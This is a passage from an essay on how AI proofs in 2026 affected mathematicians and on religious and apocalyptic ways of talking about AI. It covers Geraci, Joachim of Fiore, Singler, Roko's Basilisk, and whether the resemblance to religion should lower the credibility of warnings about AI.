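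The most common reply is that mathematicians have always produced more than theorems. Bessis made this case in April, before the biggest results, using an example from his own career. The theorem he ranks second among his results was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the paper to a journal. One of its definitions later helped him solve a well-known problem, and his reputation rests on that solution, though he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics. He calls the deductions "official math" and the intuition behind them "secret math", and complains that the profession has always rewarded official math.

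Bessis is persuasive about what mathematicians do, but the secret part of that work isn't safe from machines. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed new ideas as well as long deductions. Alpöge started the proof with an analogy to a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier related problem around 1970, and Claude then supplied many of the ideas that completed it.

The British mathematician Sarah Hart agrees with Bessis about theorems. In *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, Hart (2026) recalls that G. H. Hardy dismissed exposition in 1940 as "work for second-rate minds", and she thinks most mathematics departments still agreed with him twenty years ago. She is amused that people who never showed any interest in explaining mathematics now say that human understanding is its whole purpose, though she excepts a few, such as Tao and Tim Gowers, who had argued this for years.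 She also repeats a point of Tao's that explains the change. Mathematicians had never needed to decide what their subject was for, because teaching and public talks also helped to produce more theorems, but once machines produce the theorems, those other activities need their own justification.

Hart offers several comparisons to show that human mathematics will continue. A helicopter can reach the top of a mountain faster than a climber, but being at the top was never the point of climbing. Painting survived photography and became more adventurous. Computers have also helped mathematicians before. In the 1970s two mathematicians worked out a property of groups by hand for sizes up to 12, and a generation later Hart's students used a machine to test thousands of groups and then proved more general theorems. This last comparison is the weakest, because people still did the proving. Photography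 is a closer match, because it took over work that painters had made a living from, and they had to give people another reason to buy paintings.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT (2026) try to say what the other reasons might be. They give mathematics four functions: discovering fundamental truths, forming part of human culture, providing tools for applications, and developing people's minds. They think mathematicians will still be needed for all four. This is easiest to believe of culture and education, which involve people by definition. For discovering truths, they expect mathematicians to choose the questions, but they admit that AI may eventually do this better too. For tools, they expect many more opportunities to apply mathematics, notably in AI safety, though machines might take those up as well. Some of their other reasons concern jobs more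 than thought. For example, donors have endowed many posts specifically for mathematics, and universities change slowly.

They also want the profession to give up what they call its ownership culture, in which mathematicians earn their standing by being first to a result. Departments would hire based on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring as well as papers. This seems sensible, since a paper no longer shows that its author understands it, but hiring this way would be slower and leave more room for favouritism.

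Younger mathematicians have less time to wait for such reforms. Three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, wrote a questionnaire for their department to prepare a letter to the department about AI. The questionnaire spread to nearly 60 universities, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered anonymously. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, Romero (2026) reproduces the question that made the news, about whether the probability of their continuing in academic mathematics had changed. Almost 70 percent said that it had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3 percent expect more difficulty finding an academic post.

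The fullest report on the MIT mathematics department survey is in Chinese, DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). More than three-quarters of respondents said the speed of AI was reducing their motivation to do research. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet more than 60 percent paid for it themselves. About 17 percent of all respondents, some 45 people, were spending 200 dollars a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, mostly for fear of falling behind.

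The survey may overrepresent people who were upset, because respondents shared it with one another and chose whether to answer. A fall in someone's probability of staying could also be a change from 90 percent to 80, which isn't a decision to leave. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may well have worsened since.

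In late October Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford called a meeting at the Royal Society in London to discuss a response. The lecture hall was full and more than 750 people watched online. Green opened by saying there could be a golden age of mathematics but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*.

### Did anything end?

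Displacement is the best supported of the five claims about the end of intellectual history. Machines now find most of the important new proofs, and the October release shows that they often need no help beyond a prompt, although people had posed the problems. Nobody has yet shown a machine opening up a branch of mathematics that mathematicians find more interesting than their own. People have lost their most prestigious role, finding proofs, but they still pose problems and open up new branches, work that Bessis thinks is harder.

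Whether people can understand the results is a more complicated question. Pagel considers most of OpenAI's results unintelligible to people at present, and the lowest estimates for a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis were more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released his proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics involved. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) records the rapid developments that followed. Two days after the announcement, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. At 50 lines a page it would fill about 1,500 pages, a tenth as many as the classification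 of finite simple groups.

Nobody can yet claim to understand the proof fully. Rubinstein's guide still assumes thirteen hypotheses, and short code can be hard to follow. But this looks like a backlog that people can work through. If the proof had been beyond human minds in McGinn's sense, a guide in the language of ordinary number theory would not have got so far in two days. The year's results fit Vinge's weakly superhuman mind, which differs from a human one only in being faster. Machines may add to the backlog faster than people can clear it, though they are also doing much of the work of clearing it.

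The evidence went against the claim that earlier work would become obsolete. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis rests on Mathlib, which people built, and Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results that the proof uses. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has lost none of its value. Unfinished work was much more vulnerable, because a partial proof loses most of its value once somebody else publishes a complete one. An Italian mathematician who had spent almost 12 years on the Riemann hypothesis rushed out an incomplete manuscript at about the time of the announcement.

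Mathematics is also far from complete, though a few small areas are nearly finished. Researchers spent decades lowering the exponent for multiplying matrices, lately by thousandths at a time, and nobody will lower it below 9/4. But four of the seven Clay problems were still open at the end of November. The new method for 3-SAT gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Pagel expects the 17 million lines to contain unnoticed links between branches of mathematics, and each link would raise new questions.

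Extinction is the one claim on which the year offers no evidence, since a machine that can prove theorems might be safe or dangerous. But a profession can die out without anyone being killed, and this is the danger Romero means when he writes about empty classrooms. Tarik Aougab's *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) takes it seriously too. Some of his colleagues think only the truth matters, so society should fund whatever produces the most of it, whether that is a person, a model or anything else. Aougab replies that mathematics is a human practice by definition, which won't persuade the people who decide what to fund. His better argument is that whatever people want from mathematics, they can't achieve it themselves unless enough of them have the chance to study it. If the best students leave, the backlog of unread proofs could become permanent, even though people could have understood any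 one of them. That would resemble the loss of drive that Gunther Stent predicted, except that these students are leaving because they fear there will be no work.

### Why other subjects may go differently

Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that mathematicians "may be the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions. Other professions may not follow, because companies train their models by trial and error, rewarding them for right answers. The Straits Times notes that this method is ideal for mathematics but hard to use well in philosophy, ethics or creative writing, where people disagree about what a right answer is.

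The mathematical papers support this. Hart judged much of the October release correct, "albeit appallingly written". The model did very well at work a computer can verify and badly at explaining its work to readers, for which there is no automatic test. OpenAI has promised better exposition, which may only have been a low priority, so the next few releases will help show whether the weakness lasts.

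History also depends on evidence that nobody can derive from axioms, and a novelist's readers may care who wrote the book. Neither fully protects historians or novelists from being overtaken by AI. Gregory Conti and Henry Oliver both found AI alarmingly good at historical work in 2026, even though history has no equivalent of Lean. The lack of exact scores may only slow AI's progress in these fields.

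Machines' progress would be harder to recognise in philosophy than in mathematics. Mathematicians know that machines overtook them because both were working on the same problems, and mathematicians agree on what counts as a solution. Philosophers have never agreed on that, so if a machine wrote the best book yet on free will, they would probably still disagree in 2050 about whether it was the best.

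## Where does the apocalyptic way of talking about AI come from?

Howlett's account of the mathematicians' year has "AI apocalypse" in its title, but it is about a threat to a profession rather than to the world. Scholars of religion have spent about twenty years asking why people describe machines this way, and the evidence for their answers varies widely in strength. A few speakers openly use the Bible, and some older writers recorded where they got their ideas. More often, scholars can show only that someone grew up in a culture full of biblical images. Sometimes the only evidence is a likeness between two stories that people might have invented separately.

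### Geraci on Moravec and Kurzweil

The best-known account is by Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) named three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation in this world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that God will transform people so they can live there in purified bodies. In a 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci added an element that underlies these, a universe divided into two opposed parts.

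The elements fit together in 4 Ezra, a Jewish book written about thirty years after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in AD 70. The narrator, Ezra, asks why God lets a wicked empire prosper while his own people suffer. An angel answers that God has made two worlds and that the present one is nearly over.

Geraci found the same elements in popular science books whose authors almost all reject the God of the Bible. The main ones are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by Ray Kurzweil. Both men expect people to become immortal by "uploading", or copying their minds into computers. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) gives page references for the relevant passages, which match the ancient texts roughly as follows.

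| Element | Ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good and evil powers fight over the world (Revelation). | The mind is valuable, and the body holds it back. |
| Alienation | Ezra cannot see why the wicked prosper (4 Ezra). | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die. For Moravec the worst part of death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". |
| A new world | God makes a new heaven and a new earth (Revelation). | Thinking machines spread through space, and Kurzweil expects "dumb" matter to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". |
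| New bodies | God raises the dead in bodies that cannot decay (1 Corinthians). | People live on as software, and in a virtual world, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine". |

The ancient writers also thought God had fixed the course of history in advance, much as Kurzweil thinks his Law of Accelerating Returns makes the singularity inevitable. Both he and Moravec expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail. The timetables are similar too. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces the earth. Moravec expects robots to give people a life of leisure, which he calls "comfortable tribalism", before uploading comes.

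Geraci's evidence doesn't quite support his conclusion that belief in uploading and superhuman machines is "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". People who had never heard of the Bible also hated death and tried to escape it. Gilgamesh, the hero of a Mesopotamian poem older than the Hebrew Bible, searches for a way to live for ever, and several Chinese emperors probably died of elixirs that alchemists had promised would make them immortal. The two-stage timetable is a more specific match with apocalyptic belief, but Moravec could have got it from engineering, since a robot that does most jobs ought to be easier to build than a perfect copy of a brain.

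Kurzweil comes closest to confirming the theory. He has described his work as a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion, which shows that he sees a religious side to his work but not that he took it from Revelation. truthXchange's *Matrix or Messiah*, a critical essay by a Christian ministry, reports that he grew up as a Unitarian Universalist, in a tradition that respects many religions and seldom preaches about the Last Judgement. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted uploading by studying ancient Christianity. He makes a good case for shared culture, since Moravec and Kurzweil wrote for American readers who know the plot of Revelation even if they have never read it, but he doesn't establish that their ideas descend from Christian ones.

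Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence, because it tests the theory. If religion shapes how people talk about robots, people with other religions should talk about them differently. In Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, trees, rocks and manufactured objects can have sacred power. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them", though he has also said that nobody can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci thinks this background helps explain why the Japanese welcome robots into public life without expecting salvation from them.

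The comparison covers only Japan, which differs from the United States in many other ways, and Geraci says that it needs a lot more data. Japan also has plenty of apocalyptic fiction, including films that have shown Tokyo being destroyed since *Godzilla* in 1954.

### The Age of the Spirit

Some scholars think Geraci traced apocalyptic talk about AI to the wrong century. Joachim of Fiore, an Italian abbot who died in 1202, divided history into three ages, one for each person of the Christian Trinity. The age of the Father covered the Old Testament, and the age of the Son brought the Church. He believed the age of the Spirit was about to begin, when people would understand divine truth directly and have much less need for clergy to explain it. Joachim's scheme resembles the modern idea of progress more than Revelation does, because the best age arrives within history and grows out of the earlier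 ones.

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* that this gave inventors a religious motive, since better tools might help bring about the final age. Syed Mustafa Ali, a British critic of Geraci's work, objected in 2019 that it left Joachim out. Ali, whose main concern was race, sees talk of an AI apocalypse as a strategy for preserving white dominance. He points out that Joachim cast Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem in 1187, as an enemy of the last days. Joachim's hostility to Saladin is documented, but it is little evidence of what AI developers in California intend.

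Joachim certainly influenced some people. Columbus cited him in about 1501 to support the idea that a man from Spain would rebuild Jerusalem. In 1780 the German writer Gotthold Lessing suggested that medieval believers in the three ages had glimpsed the truth and erred only in expecting it too soon. The young Hegel read Lessing, so Joachim may have helped shape the philosophies of history that Kojève and Fukuyama later revived.

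The connection to Kurzweil is much weaker and amounts only to a resemblance. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a universe that "wakes up". Any list of six can be paired off into three, so it means little that these epochs can be matched to Joachim's three ages, with the last two as the age of the Spirit. The middle pair, brains and technology, also has no obvious correspondence to the Church.

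The political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who also gave Joachim a large role, argued in the 1950s that modern mass movements try to achieve within history, through human action, the perfection that Christians had expected God to bring at its end. People usually call this the urge to "immanentize the eschaton". Voegelin was thinking of communism and fascism. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, applies the idea to Silicon Valley, where he thinks people are repeating the old pattern without having read about it. He may be right, but if they haven't read about it, it is hard to tell whether they inherited the pattern or reinvented it.

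### Myth and memory

Other scholars are less interested in who influenced whom. The Czech scholar of cyberculture Petr Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, reads the singularity as a myth. He doesn't mean that it is false. A myth in his sense is a story that helps people make sense of their place in the world, and it can do this whether or not the predicted event happens. He finds four motifs in the story:

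1. a prophecy, which is the prediction of the singularity itself;
2. an identity crisis, as people lose their special position;
3. a threshold, on which humanity is no longer what it was and not yet what it will be;
4. salvation, when people pass beyond death into some posthuman form.

The motifs fit Kurzweil, but they are loose enough to also fit the Russian Revolution or, with some stretching, an ordinary event such as a teenager leaving for university. Mareš offers no evidence that anyone took the story from an older myth, but his argument doesn't depend on this because he is describing what the story does for people who believe it.

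Mareš goes further and treats utopia and catastrophe as a pair of opposites, each of which makes the other more persuasive. He takes this approach from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who held that people everywhere think in such pairs. Mareš then suggests that the most likely future lies somewhere between the two, but this doesn't follow, because the way people arrange their stories doesn't limit what machines will do.

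Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, compare what technology leaders say with what the prophets of the Hebrew Bible said. They accept that none of the people they study claims to draw on the prophets. In their view, the prophets left a template that speakers now follow without noticing, and this template makes audiences listen.

Lagerkvist and colleagues' best example comes from Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote in *Nexus* (2024) that AI might extinguish consciousness and turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness". The image recalls the prophet Jeremiah, who foresaw ruined cities under heavens that "had no light", echoing the darkness before creation in Genesis. Their example from Sam Altman is much weaker. In 2022 Altman told an interviewer that "we'll see in the coming years" a serious challenge to Google's search engine. Lagerkvist and colleagues connect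 the phrase with the Hebrew words for a prophet that mean "seer". They admit that it may sound commonplace but argue that it matters who says it. But telling a large audience what they will see doesn't make someone a prophet, since weather forecasters do the same.

They also note that Harari denies being a prophet, as the prophet Amos did. But if claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as signs of being one, every speaker would qualify.

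### Singler among the transhumanists

The British anthropologist Beth Singler studied people who talk about AI in apocalyptic terms. She presented her findings in April 2018 at a conference on AI and apocalypse in Bedford. The venue was a lawn that had belonged to the Panacea Society, whose members believed that Bedford was the site of the Garden of Eden.

Singler attended a two-day meeting in Britain of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. An undergraduate philosophical society organised it, and 50 or 60 people came, about four men to every woman. One speaker called for "phasing out suffering" by altering people so that they would be happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that a drug keeps content. The speaker answered that Huxley's society was stagnant, whereas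 people who were really happier would be more active and would explore. Singler told one group that their search for the ultimate basis of goodness sounded like religious talk about a deity, which they strongly denied.

She also read LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare would have a reason to punish anyone who had known it might exist and hadn't helped to build it. It might recreate dead people to torment them. Just hearing the argument would therefore put a person at risk, so people named the machine Roko's Basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers and banned the subject, but the ban made it famous. Some members said they had heard something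 like it at Sunday school. Others compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible penalty for not believing is infinite.

Singler concludes that anxiety drives both groups. The transhumanists' hopes begin with dismay at suffering and death, and their speakers, like the forum's members, want people to act before it is too late. Her observations are direct evidence of what people said and how they reacted, which most of the literature lacks. But they come from two small groups that she chose, and an alarming thread is weak evidence of what most of a forum's readers believe.

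Her most useful figures on origins come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's members. About 84 percent of respondents had no religious views, but only 30 percent came from families without any. So most of these atheists had probably encountered religion at home, which supports shared culture as a source. Her other material suggests a more recent source, Hollywood. In October 2018, when Boston Dynamics released a video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles, people on Twitter wrote things like "Kill it now" and joked about Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The second of those films is subtitled *Judgment Day*, so people who have never read the Bible may pick up some biblical language from films.

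### Abundance or extinction

People use the same apocalyptic vocabulary for opposite forecasts. Some expect the end of the present order to bring abundance or immortality, while others expect extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

Kurzweil is the main author of the hopeful form of apocalyptic talk about AI. He expects machines to match human intelligence around 2029 and the singularity to arrive around 2045, when people will merge with machines. The title of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, sounds like a street preacher's sign, perhaps as a joke. Elon Musk has predicted that money will not matter in 2036. In February 2022 Altman wrote on Twitter that people could cure all human diseases and colonise space, and acknowledged that "it sounds utopian".

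Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the title of his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" from a Richard Brautigan poem about a meadow where animals and computers live in harmony. Amodei suggests that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, and might double the human lifespan. The essay shares these promises with the apocalyptic tradition, but Amodei gives practical reasons for each forecast. He also warns against treating technological goals in religious terms, and complains about AI leaders who sound like prophets.

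Yudkowsky has written about the singularity as both a hope and a threat. His 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", published when he was a teenager, opens with the series of ever shorter doublings that Chalmers later discussed. It then calls reaching the singularity the "interim meaning of life" and urges people to hurry. By 2023 he was warning in *Time* that if the work went ahead "everyone will die, including children who did not choose this". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence need not hate people, any more than builders hate the ants on a building site. He had changed his mind about what the machines would do, but he still expected an enormous event soon.

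The same person often uses both forms. In May 2023, fifteen months after his utopian message, Altman signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Musk told an interviewer in April 2023 that AI might destroy civilisation, and later that year he joked at the launch of an armoured-looking truck that Tesla had "the finest in apocalypse technology". The two forms are compatible, since something powerful enough to cure every disease might also be powerful enough to kill everyone.

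Only the hopeful form fits Geraci's definition. In an extract from a later book, published in ThePrint, Geraci argues that most Hollywood films called apocalyptic are really eschatological, because no better world follows. By that standard, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not an apocalypse either. Unlike Revelation, it also allows people to prevent the end, because Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. A closer biblical model is Jonah, who warned Nineveh that God would destroy it in forty days, after which the people repented and God spared them.

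The billionaire investor Peter Thiel draws openly on the Bible. In autumn 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. According to press reports, Thiel argued that such a figure would win power by talking constantly about disaster and promising to keep everyone safe. He named Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once funded, among the people who might prepare the way for the Antichrist by trying to stop technology. Thiel is a Christian, and he was using Christian doctrine to attack people who warn about AI rather than borrowing Christian images to describe it.

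Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, brought theology openly into the subject before Thiel did, and the religious influence on his work is well documented. Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* describes how he lectured at Yale on religion and science and turned the lectures into *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). A golem is a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. Wiener compared the misuse of automatic machines to the sin of sorcery, and warned against using them for private profit or nuclear war.

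### "The rapture of the nerds"

The best-known joke about the singularity, that it is "the Rapture for nerds", came from science fiction writers. Many evangelical Protestants, especially in the United States, believe that Christ will suddenly carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind, an event they call the Rapture. The joke appears in *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod, as quoted in a review by the American statistician Cosma Shalizi. The novel's heroine fights posthuman minds and does not want to join them.

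The wording had changed by 2007, when the novelist Cory Doctorow, in a column for the science fiction magazine Locus, credited MacLeod with "the rapture of the nerds". Doctorow aimed the phrase at the hope of uploading, and called the singularity a "progressive apocalypse" in which people have so much progress that they run out of it. A year later his friend Charles Stross used it against other writers. Canavan (2008) quotes him as saying that many of them had misunderstood Vinge and used the singularity as "magic pixie dust that could do anything". Stross did not object to Vinge's own idea, which he had used in several novels.

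Doctorow and Stross used the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" as the title of a 2012 comic novel about a man who dislikes technology and has to serve on a jury that decides which inventions to release. By then, the phrase's origin was already unclear. In The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of the book, one reader was sure they had seen the phrase before, and another pointed out that MacLeod had used it, "approximately".

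People outside fiction also made the same comparison seriously. In 2010 the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier complained that books about the singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. More recently, people have also used the phrase against those who expect disaster. It fits them somewhat less well, because the Rapture appeals to believers as an escape, and Yudkowsky forecasts that nobody will escape.

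### Refusing both heaven and hell

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, told Gilman in 2026 that people expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me". Kelly calls himself a "protopian", meaning that he expects life to improve slowly and unevenly, with new problems at each step. He says that paradise would bore him. He also argues that people can recognise a singularity only afterwards. Language was one, he says, but no early speaker could have announced that it was about to reorganise human society. Because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off, people can keep saying indefinitely that the AI singularity is about to happen.

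Shalizi had made a similar argument in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), where he proposed that the singularity has already happened, that it was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. By then, technology had grown exponentially and in ways nobody could predict, and it had changed almost everything about how people lived. On this view, a singularity is a very large event, but history continues after it.

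Kelly is religious, and traces his faith to an experience in Jerusalem on Easter morning. Other religious people object to the borrowing on theological grounds. truthXchange holds that merging with a superintelligence would blur the line between creature and God, which union with Christ preserves. Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian who has also taught computer science, has contrasted uploading with the Christian hope of resurrection since 2002. Christians have traditionally expected God to raise the body as well as the soul, so a plan to discard the body and live as software is closer to views the early Church condemned. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Jewish thought, calls transhumanism a "secularist faith" and considers its pursuit of perfection misguided.

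These objections matter mainly to people who already hold the doctrines in question. Whether the resemblance should trouble anyone else is a separate question. But the objections do count against any simple account in which Christian ideas became Silicon Valley's, because the people who know Christianity best think Silicon Valley's version gets the religion's central promise wrong.

Not every Christian objects to technologists using apocalyptic language. Michael Paulus took up the same comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination* (Paulus, 2022), a lecture at Seattle Pacific University, a Christian institution. He later wrote a book arguing that the Christian apocalyptic imagination could improve how people think about AI and use it. Revelation offers some support for his argument, since it ends with people living in a city that has come down from heaven to earth,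 whereas the minds Moravec describes leave their bodies and set off into space.

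## Does the resemblance to religion count against the claims?

Some theologians dislike the technologists' idea of the end because it gets Christianity wrong. Secular critics more often dislike it because it resembles Christianity at all. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council in New York, cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 occasions when somebody announced that the end of the world was near. Most of these people were drawing on Judaism, Christianity or Islam, and the world is still here. Thelot finds six stages in most stories of this kind:

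1. The present world is bad.
2. A prophet warns of a coming cataclysm.
3. People go through a time of suffering.
4. Humanity's survival is in doubt.
5. God, or some last-minute discovery, saves it.
6. A perfect world begins.

In the AI version, people have weak bodies and limited minds, and technologists foretell superintelligence. Workers lose their jobs, and a machine with the wrong values threatens everyone. A brilliant researcher then works out how to give it the right values, and abundance follows. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

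Hardly anyone tells that whole story, though. Kurzweil foresees the paradise, while Yudkowsky foresees only the destruction. The stages also fit true warnings. Thelot's own example of a last-minute rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid, and if astronomers really found one heading for the earth, their warning would fit most of the stages.

A better version of the argument is about why people believe such things:

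1. For many centuries people have believed that the world was about to end, whether or not anything threatened it.
2. They have been wrong every time.
3. The same habits of mind lead people to believe that AI will destroy the world or perfect it.
4. So the fact that people believe this, however many or clever they are, gives little reason to think it is true.

This version sets the believers' opinions aside without concluding that AI is safe. The claim is then as likely as it would be if nobody had ever believed it.

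### The genetic fallacy

It would be the genetic fallacy to go further and call the claim false because of its origin. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom". This idea resembled Genesis, and the British astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe with no beginning, thought the resemblance explained why people found it attractive. Hoyle may have been right about that, but in 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation from every part of the sky, which fitted Lemaître's kind of theory much better than Hoyle's. Similarly, even if Geraci could show that the hope of uploading descends from Revelation, engineers would still have to find out whether uploading works.

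In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan describes an earlier dispute of this kind between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was Christian eschatology in disguise. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that people had come to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive while their own knowledge and inventions accumulated. But Christianity had also taught Europeans to expect an answer about where all history is heading. When the Christian answer failed, people tried to use the idea of progress to answer that question too, which it could not do.

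Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, thinks something similar may be happening with AI. He distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. In an apocalypse, good triumphs and history proves to have had a purpose, but after an extinction the universe continues with nobody left to care. The fear of extinction is therefore modern, though people may still stretch it to satisfy old religious needs. His main example is the expectation that a well-aligned superintelligence would bring history to a final, perfect state. He suspects he overreached in this way at the end of his own book.

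The resemblance to religion seems best used for deciding which parts of a forecast to check most carefully, but it doesn't show whether those parts are true. Moynihan himself thinks the risks from AI are real.

Rejecting claims because they sound religious would also rule out too many of them. Moynihan notes that opponents of climate science call its researchers fanatics. The American investor Marc Andreessen regards warnings about AI as religious speculation, but his own manifesto in favour of technology is full of sentences that begin "We believe". The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) compares one of them to a creed. If sounding religious refuted a forecast, it would refute both Andreessen's hopes and the fears he mocks. Kevin Kelly's forecast of slow, uneven improvement would then be accepted by default, without anyone having examined the technology.

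### When origins are evidence

Origins do matter in one way. If people would believe a claim whether or not it was true, their belief is not evidence for it. Similarly, when a faulty smoke alarm goes off at six every evening, nobody learns from it whether the kitchen is on fire. There might be a fire, but somebody has to go and look to find out.

Some evidence suggests that belief in the AI claims rests partly on something other than technical evidence. I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion when computers could barely play draughts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 because he was worried about AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) report that he thinks optimists and pessimists about technology differ in temperament rather than on technical questions, and that he attributes his own concern to being "mildly depressed". If he is right,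 his concern partly reflects his temperament rather than the risks of AI.

The timing counts against the idea that AI researchers would have held these beliefs regardless of the evidence. In 2007, as Fisher and Severini also report, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that the vast majority of his colleagues in universities and industry were deeply sceptical of views like Kurzweil's. By May 2023, many of the field's leading figures had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Both the hopes and the fears assume very capable machines. Researchers had not become more familiar with religious ideas of apocalypse in those sixteen years; the main change was that machines had become more capable. Hinton had thought that machines cleverer than people were thirty to fifty years away, but he changed his mind after seeing what language models could do. Money and publicity had also grown,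 so the timing doesn't prove that researchers were responding to evidence.

Other critics attribute the claims to self-interest, though they disagree about whose. Andreessen has accused some people who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would protect their companies from competition. The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, says that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who promise that superintelligence will solve everything. Self-interest is a good reason to discount what someone asks others to take on trust, but a poor reason to ignore an argument that anyone can check. The charge of self-interest also doesn't fit Hinton very well, since he gave up his job.

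### How much should the tone count?

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student essay, expresses 95 percent confidence that the resemblance to religious stories should make predictions about AI less credible, but uncertainty about how much less. An example with invented figures shows what the size of the reduction depends on.

Imagine 1,000 warnings of some great catastrophe, of which 10 percent are true. That makes 100 true warnings and 900 false alarms. Suppose that 80 percent of the false alarms sound apocalyptic, which is 720, and so do 60 percent of the true warnings, which is 60. Someone who hears an apocalyptic warning is hearing one of these 780. The chance that it is true is

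60 ÷ 780 ≈ 7.7 percent.

So the tone has lowered the chance from 10 percent to 7.7, which is not much. Now suppose that only 20 percent of true warnings sound apocalyptic. The chance is then

20 ÷ (20 + 720) ≈ 2.7 percent.

An apocalyptic tone counts against a warning only if it is more common in false warnings than in true ones.

Nobody has counted, so all these figures are guesses, but some are easier to defend than others. The 20 percent figure assumes that people who correctly foresee enormous catastrophes write about them soberly four times in five. Engineers who expect a dam to burst may do so, but nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and the true warnings about them sounded apocalyptic. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors build a peaceful world state. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932,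 and it helped him see the possible consequences of a nuclear chain reaction when he thought of the idea a year later. The novel includes nearly all of Thelot's stages, and Wells was right about the bombs but not about the world state.

A warning of human extinction can hardly avoid sounding apocalyptic, even if it is true. If 95 percent of false alarms and 90 percent of true warnings have that tone, it would lower a 10 percent chance that a warning is true by only about half a percentage point, to 9.5 percent. A large reduction for tone alone is therefore hard to justify. Someone who arrived at 10 percent by considering how often apocalyptic warnings have come true has already allowed for the tone and shouldn't subtract anything more.

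### Which earlier warnings are comparable?

The 10 percent in the example was also invented. A real figure would depend almost entirely on which earlier warnings we chose to group AI warnings with.

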